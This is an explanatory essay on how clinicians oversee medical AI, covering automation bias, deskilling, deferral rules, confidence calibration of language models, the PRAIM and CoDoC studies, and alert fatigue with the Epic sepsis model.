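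The trial can't test this objection because it compared good and bad advice from only one source. A better design would give physicians the same cases with identically worded suggestions, some right and some wrong, and randomly label each suggestion as coming from an AI, a senior colleague or a reference text. One group would get no suggestions. Zwaan and colleagues would be right if the wrong suggestions did equal damage under every label, while greater damage under the AI label would show an effect specific to automation.

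Such a trial should tell doctors that every source has the same track record. Otherwise, they may follow one source more readily because they think it is usually right, which is sensible and not a bias. The trial should also include cases where the source fails to mention something important, since automation bias includes errors of omission. A doctor may treat silence from a monitoring program as an all-clear, but probably wouldn't treat a colleague's silence that way.

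If physicians in a study write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion, researchers can count how often the advice turns a right answer into a wrong one and how often it does the reverse. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies that used this order, including one in which 21 medical professionals from the University Hospital of Siena classified 20 heart tracings with help from a simulated AI. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, so some participants should skip this step.

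If a doctor accepts 40% of wrong recommendations, *w* in the veto formula is 0.40 whether or not a colleague would have been equally persuasive. The dispute does affect which remedy to choose. If wrong suggestions mislead doctors whatever their source, a course about language models probably won't fix the problem, and hospitals would do better to teach people to check suggestions in general. Qazi's trial can't show whether the 20-hour course helped, because everyone took it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, tested warning cues. The source of the advice also matters because a mistaken colleague misleads the people in the room, while one program can give the same bad advice on every ward that uses it.

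### Better than the doctor, but often not better than the AI

The experiments with planted errors show what happens when advice is bad. Across a normal mix of good and bad advice, clinicians generally do better with AI than without it. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies of language models published between January 2020 and June 2025, with 498 physicians. The models improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect.

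A broader analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, according to *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times opinion article by the hospital physician Rajiva Gupta. But fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs did better than both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. Gupta doesn't name the analysis or say which AI models and tasks it covered, so the seven-point gain is hard to apply to any particular hospital.

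A clinician working with an AI can do much better than the clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone. For example, a doctor might be right 80% of the time alone and 89.5% of the time with an AI that would be right 90% of the time by itself. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and the model alone scored higher than the physicians who were using it.

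Newer studies don't clearly show that clinicians working with AI do better than AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the pair did not always beat the AI in studies that tested the clinician, the AI and the two together. In a 2026 simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians with AI help did about as well as the AI by itself. The odds ratio was 1.24 in favour of the assisted physicians, but the confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so the study could easily have missed a large difference in either direction.

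The same pattern appears outside medicine, where there is far more data. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution. However, the same researchers found much the same thing in a conventional 2024 review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

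That earlier review also helps explain the result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the pair beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. We would expect this from the veto formula. If an AI is right 70% of the time, the odds that it is right are only 2.3 to one, and a moderately discerning doctor can improve on it. At 95% the odds are 19 to one, and very few people are that discerning. In the 2026 data, people also gained more from AI when it was better than they were, so doctors are least likely to improve on the AI that helps them most.

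These averages may not hold in every setting, partly because most of the experiments had people and AI do the same task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the two handled different parts of the work, which is consistent with Sivaraman and colleagues' criticism of experiments on clinicians. This was an exploratory comparison between studies, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement.

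The other reason is that people may need time to learn when an AI goes wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 studies in the 2024 review and argues that the review reached its pessimistic conclusion because the experimenters gave too little attention to learning. That is plausible, since someone who sees 20 cases in an afternoon has little chance to discover where an AI tends to err. But a hospital doctor won't necessarily do better, because learning requires finding out who was right. A radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning may not hear about the cancer for two years, and a doctor who raises a vasopressor dose never sees how the patient would have done on the old dose.

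### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Working with AI could also make clinicians worse at spotting its errors, if they stop using the skill they need to spot them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

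Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector, Olympus's ENDO-AID CADe, in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the detector on or off by date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector's introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a comment that Scimex published, Omer Ahmad of University College London, who wasn't involved in the study, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

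The size and speed of the drop are surprising. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the period analysed they did 734 examinations with AI, or about 39 each, though their real exposure was somewhat greater because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre. A lapse of attention on the days without AI seems the more likely cause, since it is hard to believe that doctors this experienced forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy video when an AI was marking polyps. Such a lapse would also do harm, but it might be much easier to reverse than lost skill.

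The AI may not have caused the drop. The study was observational, and much else changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations analysed rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, regards as an important gap.

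The patients also changed. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues note that this should have raised the detection rate. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The drop in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, though Zhou thinks differences between the patients probably still distorted the result somewhat.

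The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. The detection rate in those examinations was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though chance could explain that difference. If the doctors had only come to rely on the detector, one would expect their detection rate to recover when it was on. A faster pace or a different mix of patients would lower the rate with or without the AI. The drop without the AI was also much larger for the five female endoscopists (15.1 points) than for the 14 men (2.9 points, which chance could explain). There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women so much more, so a few individuals may account for much of the result.

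Budzyń and colleagues instead use the same numbers to suggest that randomised trials of polyp detectors may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse from using AI on other days. Within the second period, the AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection with AI was no higher than it had been in the first period. Zhou finds their explanation hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before. Her own unit at Stanford tried a different detector for three months and saw no significant benefit. Its detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without.

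Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the drop but interpret it as "skill reallocation" in a letter that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An endoscopist with a reliable detector might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden stretches of bowel. They consider this harmless as long as doctors keep enough unaided skill for the times when the AI is absent or misleading. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. That seems sensible whatever caused the Polish result. But if the endoscopists had moved their effort somewhere more useful, detection with the AI on should have risen above the old level, and it didn't.

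Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They want rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real, and the original paper suggests randomised crossover trials. Researchers could assign each endoscopist to some months with AI and some without, in random order, and measure unaided detection and withdrawal time after each period. That would remove most of the problems with comparing autumn 2021 to early 2022.

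Even a confirmed drop in unaided detection wouldn't directly give *w*, because the Polish study didn't measure how often endoscopists found the adenomas that the detector missed. The two rates are probably related, since finding those adenomas requires searching the whole image and not just the marked parts, but a study would have to test this.

### What stronger models would change

Most of these experiments used older AI. The physicians in Qazi's study consulted GPT-4o, and the Polish centres installed their detector in 2021. A stronger model would make fewer errors, which is good for patients, but it would also make the clinician's veto harder to justify. In the table below, the clinician is the same as in the second example, accepting 95% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and only the AI changes.

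| AI alone is right | The pair is right | Effect of the veto | Share of right advice the clinician must accept to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88.0% | +8.0 points | 85.0% |
| 90% | 91.5% | +1.5 points | 93.3% |
| 95% | 93.25% | −1.75 points | 96.8% |
| 99% | 94.65% | −4.35 points | 99.4% |

As the AI's errors become rarer, *r* matters more and *w* less. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the clinician in the table catches six errors in every 1,000 cases and introduces about 50. Even if this clinician caught all ten of the AI's errors (*w* = 0), they would still introduce about 50 of their own. They would improve accuracy most by no longer rejecting correct advice.

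Overruling the AI can still help if the clinician does it only with a concrete reason, such as having seen the nurse change the syringe. Suppose this clinician rejects 30% of wrong advice and only 0.2% of right advice. That catches three errors per 1,000 cases and introduces two. This is half as many catches as before, but the veto now does slightly more good than harm. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a veto based on information the AI lacks can remain useful much longer than one based on a general feeling that the answer looks wrong.

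The clinician's behaviour would probably change as well. Someone who reviews 20 recommendations per shift encounters two errors per shift if the AI is right 90% of the time, one every five shifts at 99%, and one every 50 shifts at 99.9%. Clinicians get little practice at catching errors that rare, and after a few hundred good recommendations in a row, it's reasonable to look less closely. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since a better model should remove the obvious ones first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. All of this would raise *w*.

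In the extreme case where the clinician accepts everything the AI recommends, *r* and *w* are both 1, and the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might see excellent results and conclude that its human oversight was working, even though its clinicians had stopped providing any.

Practising with the AI off, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest, would help clinicians maintain their ability to work without it. Rejecting a plausible but wrong recommendation is a somewhat different skill, which they could practise on simulated cases with planted errors, similar to those Qazi's group used. If the hospital included enough correct recommendations, it could also roughly estimate its own *w* and *r* by counting how many errors its staff caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected.

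## When should the AI ask a clinician to step in?

A hospital could let the AI proceed in most cases and hand over only those where a clinician is likely to do better, instead of having a clinician review every recommendation. Researchers call it selective prediction when the AI declines to answer, and deferral when the case goes to a clinician.

Whether the AI should ask depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong about this patient, *h* the probability that the clinician would be wrong, *C* the cost of an error, and *k* the cost of interrupting the clinician, including any harm to other patients who have to wait. If the AI goes ahead alone, the expected cost is p·C. If it asks, the expected cost is h·C + k. So it should ask when

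(p − h)·C > k, which is the same as p > h + k/C.

Suppose *h* is 0.08, an error causes 100 units of harm and an interruption causes 2. The AI should then ask whenever *p* is above 0.10. If a recommendation has a 15% chance of being wrong, going ahead causes 15 units of harm on average and asking causes 10. At 9%, going ahead causes 9 and asking still causes 10, so the AI should not ask, even though the clinician is slightly more accurate.

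Both probabilities are specific to the patient. Patients who are hard for the AI are often hard for clinicians too, so an AI that used the clinician's average error rate would ask too often. The clinician also has to judge the case properly when asked. A clinician who tends to go along with the AI's suggestion has a high *h* in the cases where the AI is wrong.

The threshold for asking rises when the clinician is overloaded. If a resident with too many patients is wrong 12% of the time and each interruption carries a penalty of 6, the AI should ask only when its recommendation has more than an 18% chance of being wrong. That is the right choice given the staffing, but a poor result for patients, because the AI now goes ahead with every recommendation below that threshold. It may be better to send the question to someone less busy.

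The threshold also changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Suppose the AI estimates a probability *q* that a patient is deteriorating, and the clinician misses 8% of deteriorating patients and wrongly treats 8% of stable ones. If either error carries a loss of 100 and asking carries a loss of 2, the AI should ask when *q* is between 10% and 90%. If the loss from a miss rises to 500, the expected loss is 500*q* for leaving the patient alone, 100(1 − *q*) for treating, and 40*q* + 8(1 − *q*) + 2 for asking. Asking then has the lowest expected loss when *q* is between about 2% and 68%. The AI therefore has to be almost certain that a patient is stable before it stays silent, but it can start treatment with much less certainty.

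### From a confidence score to a decision

Chow's rule, from 1970, is the simplest way to apply this. It gives deferral a fixed penalty, *c*, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The AI estimates a probability for each possible answer and defers if the highest is below 1 − *c*. In the first example, *c* is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, so the AI needs to be at least 90% confident to go ahead.

To decide whether to ask a clinician, the software only needs to place the probability on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which *c* is 0.2 and any probability above 0.8 leads to the same decision, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. But the rule assumes that the probabilities are true, and it performs badly when the estimates are far off, according to earlier work cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification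 with Reject Option* (2010).

Chow's rule also doesn't account for clinicians being better with some patients than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, let the error rates of both the AI and the expert vary from case to case. Their method needs past cases that record the data the AI would see, the right answer and the expert's decision. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the model for the right answer and, if the expert got that case right, also for choosing "defer". They prove that the ideal solution to this training problem is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI. They also allow for a penalty for consulting the expert, which turns their rule into the one at the start of this section.

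Mozannar and Sontag show how training the AI as usual and then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the expert's can fail. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases has to fit both groups at once, and fits neither well. It would do better to specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, but it can only learn this if its training takes the expert into account.

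The clinician may also have information that the AI lacks, such as the unrecorded syringe change in the septic patient's case. Even without that information, the AI might learn from past cases that bedside clinicians do better than it does when blood pressure falls suddenly on a steady vasopressor dose. But someone would have to establish who was right in each case, which is hard for vasopressor doses.

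Better uncertainty estimates can save clinicians a lot of time. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, 2022) added them to a learned deferral system for detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms).

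### Returning several answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used it to test language models on medical exam questions. The simpler of their two versions works like this:

1. Set aside some questions with known answers. They used 30% of each dataset.
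2. Score each question as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
3. Find the score that 90% of these questions don't exceed.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose own score is no higher than that.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.15 to stay in the set. For the septic patient, a program might assign 0.55 to worsening shock, 0.25 to an interrupted drug supply, 0.12 to bleeding and 0.08 to a heart rhythm problem. The set would contain the first two. Since they call for opposite responses, the program should ask a clinician to step in. Even a doctor who knew nothing about the syringe would then have a reason to check the pump.

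The 90% is an average over many patients, and it may not hold for a particular kind of patient. The AI may also be right less than 90% of the time when it returns a single answer. Suppose it returns several answers in 400 of 1,000 cases and one answer in the other 600. If 98% of the sets with several answers contain the right one, the overall guarantee holds even if only 508 of the 600 single answers, or about 85%, are correct. A hospital that lets the AI act on single answers needs a guarantee about those cases specifically.

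*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a way to set the threshold for when an AI should answer a medical question. The method tests possible thresholds on questions with known answers and picks the one that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping its error rate on them below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. With a limit of 15%, the system answered about 55% of the questions on which its first eight attempts all agreed, and 9% of those answers were wrong. A 15% limit would be far too high for most high-risk tasks. The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as those used to choose the threshold. If a unit tunes its software on surgical patients and then admits mostly transplant patients, the guarantee no longer applies, and the unit can't detect this from the calculation.

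### CoDoC: deferral on old records

Researchers at Google and elsewhere built CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) to let an existing AI defer to clinicians without changing the AI itself. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right at each confidence score, and defers at scores where the clinicians do better.

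They tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 British women who had been for breast screening, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to the usual double reading, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women at the same cancer detection rate, and readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. They report a 25% reduction in false positives, but their specificities (96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC) imply a reduction closer to 20%.

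The results for tuberculosis were more mixed. On chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems. The researchers tested whether any rule based on confidence scores could have improved the other two by training a very flexible one on the test data itself, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even this rule barely beat the AI alone. Both systems were already much better than the radiologists, so there were few cases worth handing over to them.

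These results come from a simulation on old records, using opinions that radiologists gave while reading an ordinary mix of images. A radiologist who received only the cases that were difficult for an AI might read them more carefully, or might get tired. Dvijotham and colleagues say that prospective studies would have to confirm the benefit.

### PRAIM: a second look in live screening

The German PRAIM study tested a form of deferral in live breast screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A program called Vara MG scored each examination and applied two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal, placed the most suspicious 1.5% under a "safety net", and left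 the rest unclassified. Two radiologists still read every examination.

The safety net did nothing until a radiologist had finished reading. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious examinations to be clear, the program showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could then change or keep the assessment.

This happened in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in which at least one radiologist used the AI. The radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds on a safety-net examination and 30 on one without a tag, so finding each cancer took very roughly 13 minutes of extra reading, as well as the recalls. In terms of the rule, *k* was tiny compared with *C*. Eisemann and colleagues state that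 these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some.

Overall, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These figures are adjusted, and the adjustment matters a lot. The study did not randomise the women. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group. Before this adjustment, the AI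 group had a clearly higher recall rate (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and only a slightly higher detection rate (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000).

The adjustment seems reasonable, because the researchers found a difference of only 0.8% in a placebo analysis, where the AI should have had no effect. But an observational study can't rule out that radiologists chose to use the AI for reasons nobody recorded. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too. The study also doesn't show whether radiologists were right to dismiss the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had a cancer that appeared later, which is why the researchers planned two to three years of follow-up.

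PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if radiologists stopped reading the examinations that the AI tags as normal. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that tag in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. The researchers calculated that without those readings the workload would fall by 57% and detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the comparison group. However, no one tested this on real patients, and even MASAI kept at least one human reading for everyone.

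### When the AI misjudges its own chance of error

All of these methods rely on an estimate of *p*, which can be badly wrong for a patient unlike those in the developers' data. A classifier has to divide its probability among the conditions it was trained to identify. If an unusual patient resembles people with one of those conditions in the features the software measures, the classifier can give a confident score for a condition the patient doesn't have. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports a similar failure in language models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which were overconfident on a set of clinical problems and got many of them wrong.

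Confidence scores can also become inaccurate after a hospital installs the software. Suppose the AI estimates its probability of error, *p*, at 0.08 for a group of patients, but new equipment or a different mix of patients has raised the true figure to 0.14. With a threshold of 0.10, the AI won't ask a clinician about any of these patients, though it should ask about all of them. Reviewers auditing 200 such cases would find about 28 errors instead of the expected 16, but only if someone had established the right answer in each case.

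*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers in Britain tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services, then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold. Scores could also drift after installation, or shift when the software is updated. PRAIM's software went through ten updates during the study, three of which changed the AI models.

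CoDoC worked fairly well after a similar change. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved a mammography AI to a new American population, its accuracy fell. They retrained only the deferral part on local cases, and the AI and radiologists together still did better than either alone. They used 8,783 local cases with known outcomes, 139 of them cancers, though they report that about 40 cases were enough for some improvement.

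### How sure are language models?

Language models can report their confidence in words or as a percentage. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams and had them rate their certainty in each answer from 0 to 100. The study measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

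| Model | Right answers | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |

A gap of six points is large relative to a threshold of *p* = 0.10. The gap varied by specialty, from 4.1 points for skin disease to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. A hospital that set one threshold for every department would get very different results in each.

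A small average gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't make a model good at choosing which cases to hand over. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The evidence conflicts on whether models' confidence is higher when they are right. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant correlation between GPT-5's confidence and whether it was right. *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* used real patients with hip impingement and found a strong positive correlation for the same model, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. The type of task may explain the difference, but neither result justifies relying on a model's confidence in another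 specialty without testing it there.

The difficulty of the case also matters. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. That study wasn't about medicine, but if the pattern holds there, an AI that defers when its confidence is low would interrupt doctors needlessly over easy cases and fail to ask when it needs help with hard ones.

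*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when no good answer is available. On 500 intact exam questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80.9%, close to its accuracy. When the researchers replaced the right answer with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose that option in only 19.2% of cases and GPT-4o in 38.2%. Warning GPT-5 that the intact questions might be missing clinical details hardly changed its confidence.

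The test is somewhat artificial. It removed the correct option but kept all the patient's details, so a model used to exams might reasonably pick the best remaining option. GPT-5's average confidence also fell to 69.1%, and it gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence in only 18.6% of cases. So a hospital that sent every answer below 80% confidence to a doctor would have caught most of the errors, even though the model rarely abstained. The doctor would also have received many correct answers, but the result still suggests that the hospital should set the threshold itself rather than rely on the model to abstain.

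Another common approach is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Wang, Wang and Yang found that this can also fail. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same answer eight times out of eight on 746 medical exam questions, and was wrong on 100 of them. When they then showed the model evidence against its answers, it changed wrong answers more often (14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test) than right ones (3.3% to 5.5%). This difference is a useful signal, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

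Newer models won't necessarily solve this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, found that larger models and more reasoning usually improved calibration, but newer models were not always better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested open models on questions about medical images and found that every model was overconfident and larger ones were no better. All of these tests use set questions, and a ward is likely to be harder.

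### Reasons to ask other than low confidence

Because confidence scores can fail silently, hospitals need some triggers that don't depend on them.

The best-tested trigger is disagreement between the AI and the clinician. PRAIM's safety net worked this way. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes using an AI as an additional reader after two radiologists. The images it flagged went to a further review, which found additional cancers. The clinician has to form an opinion first, so this trigger saves no work, and it can't help when the clinician and the AI are wrong in the same way. It can also fire often. *AI clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023) reports that radiologists and a chest X-ray program in routine use disagreed in 6.5% of cases. PRAIM's alerts appeared in fewer than 1%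 of examinations because the program issued them only when it rated an examination highly suspicious.

Missing data should be a separate trigger, since the AI's confidence may not reflect it. When Machcha and colleagues removed key details from medical questions, the models became only slightly less certain. Giving them an explicit option to abstain had a much larger effect. A simple checklist may be more reliable than either the model's confidence or an option to abstain. If the septic patient's program had required a record of whether the pump had run without interruption for the past ten minutes, it would have flagged the missing entry. The nurse knew the answer and could have given it in a few seconds, so *k* would have been lower than for a call to the consultant.

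The software can also check whether the patient belongs to a group that the developers tested. If they tested nobody over 75, the software should request a review for a 78-year-old, however high the confidence score. This check only works for characteristics that someone thought to list. CoDoC had no access to patients' ages, but it still deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

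An error does more harm when the next step is irreversible. Keep *h* at 0.08 and *k* at 2, and suppose a small, easily reversed increase in norepinephrine does only 10 units of harm if it is wrong. The threshold is then 0.28, and the AI can usually go ahead. If a wrong chemotherapy dose does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold is 0.082, and the AI should ask in almost every case where the clinician is more likely to be right.

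But the threshold never falls below *h*, however high the cost, so by this rule it does harm to ask someone who is more likely than the AI to be wrong. If a hospital wants a person to approve every irreversible step, it should make sure the person has the time and information to do better than the AI.

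## How should the AI signal that a clinician is needed?

Even a well-timed request for help from an AI achieves nothing if the clinician dismisses it. Clinicians dismiss many alerts, including correct ones, partly because most of the alerts they get are false.

Suppose a program monitors 1,000 ward patients, 2% of whom are deteriorating. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients. Its specificity is 90%, so it also flags 10% of the 980 stable patients, or 98 people. Staff get 114 alerts, and only 14% of them are correct. The program is reasonably accurate, but stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to one, so a modest error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

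There is a 40% chance that a nurse's first six alerts from this program are all false. After enough false alerts, people respond more slowly or stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. They then miss some true alerts, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from false ones.

Alerts with a low hit rate can still be useful. If each check takes five minutes, answering all 114 alerts takes nine and a half hours, or about 36 minutes for each deteriorating patient found. Most hospitals would consider that time well spent. Most of PRAIM's safety-net alerts didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis either, but they were rare, and the radiologist could check one by looking at the same image again.

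A high override rate isn't necessarily bad. If the staff judged all 114 alerts perfectly, they would override 98, or 86%. To know whether overrides are a problem, a hospital has to find out how many were mistakes.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold, which means missing more patients. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Patients missed |
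|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| Stricter | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 29% | 8 |
| Strictest | 40% | 99% | 8 | 10 | 45% | 12 |

Which threshold finds the most deteriorating patients depends on how often staff answer alerts. If fatigued staff answer half of the alerts at the lenient threshold, they find eight of these patients. If they answer 90% at the stricter threshold, they find about 11 and make fewer checks. A less sensitive program can therefore protect more patients, provided that having fewer alerts leads staff to answer a larger share of them.

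### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals have installed a sepsis model from Epic, which supplies electronic patient records. In 2021, researchers published a test of the model's first version on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. That is close to the imaginary program's 14%, but the model was far less sensitive, missing 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

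Many of the Epic sepsis model's correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have prompted timely treatment for about one flagged patient in 38. The Michigan team attributed this to Epic having, in essence, trained the model to predict sepsis at the time clinicians recognised it. When the team used a different definition of sepsis and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and the 76–83% Epic had reported.

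*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version of the model in two county emergency departments. Across 145,885 visits, the median lead time was zero minutes, so half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis. About 31% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis at some point, but only 7.6% of alerts were correct when the researchers required sepsis within a six-hour window.

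Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, using an international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82–92% of the time, a large improvement, but it still produced a great many alerts, most of them false, partly because sepsis is uncommon. The researchers advised hospitals to test the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

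Alerts for deterioration in general probably have the same problem. TechTarget reported that Epic's Deterioration Index scored 79% on this measure in a review by Northwell Health researchers.

### Designing an alert that someone will act on

AI Consult, the language-model program from Kenya, is a well-documented attempt to avoid alert fatigue. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads their notes during the visit and looks for mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, describe how the design evolved.

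In the first version of Penda's AI tool, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits, but a button mostly helps clinicians who already suspect a problem. Penda also found many cases in which clinicians didn't act on correct feedback.

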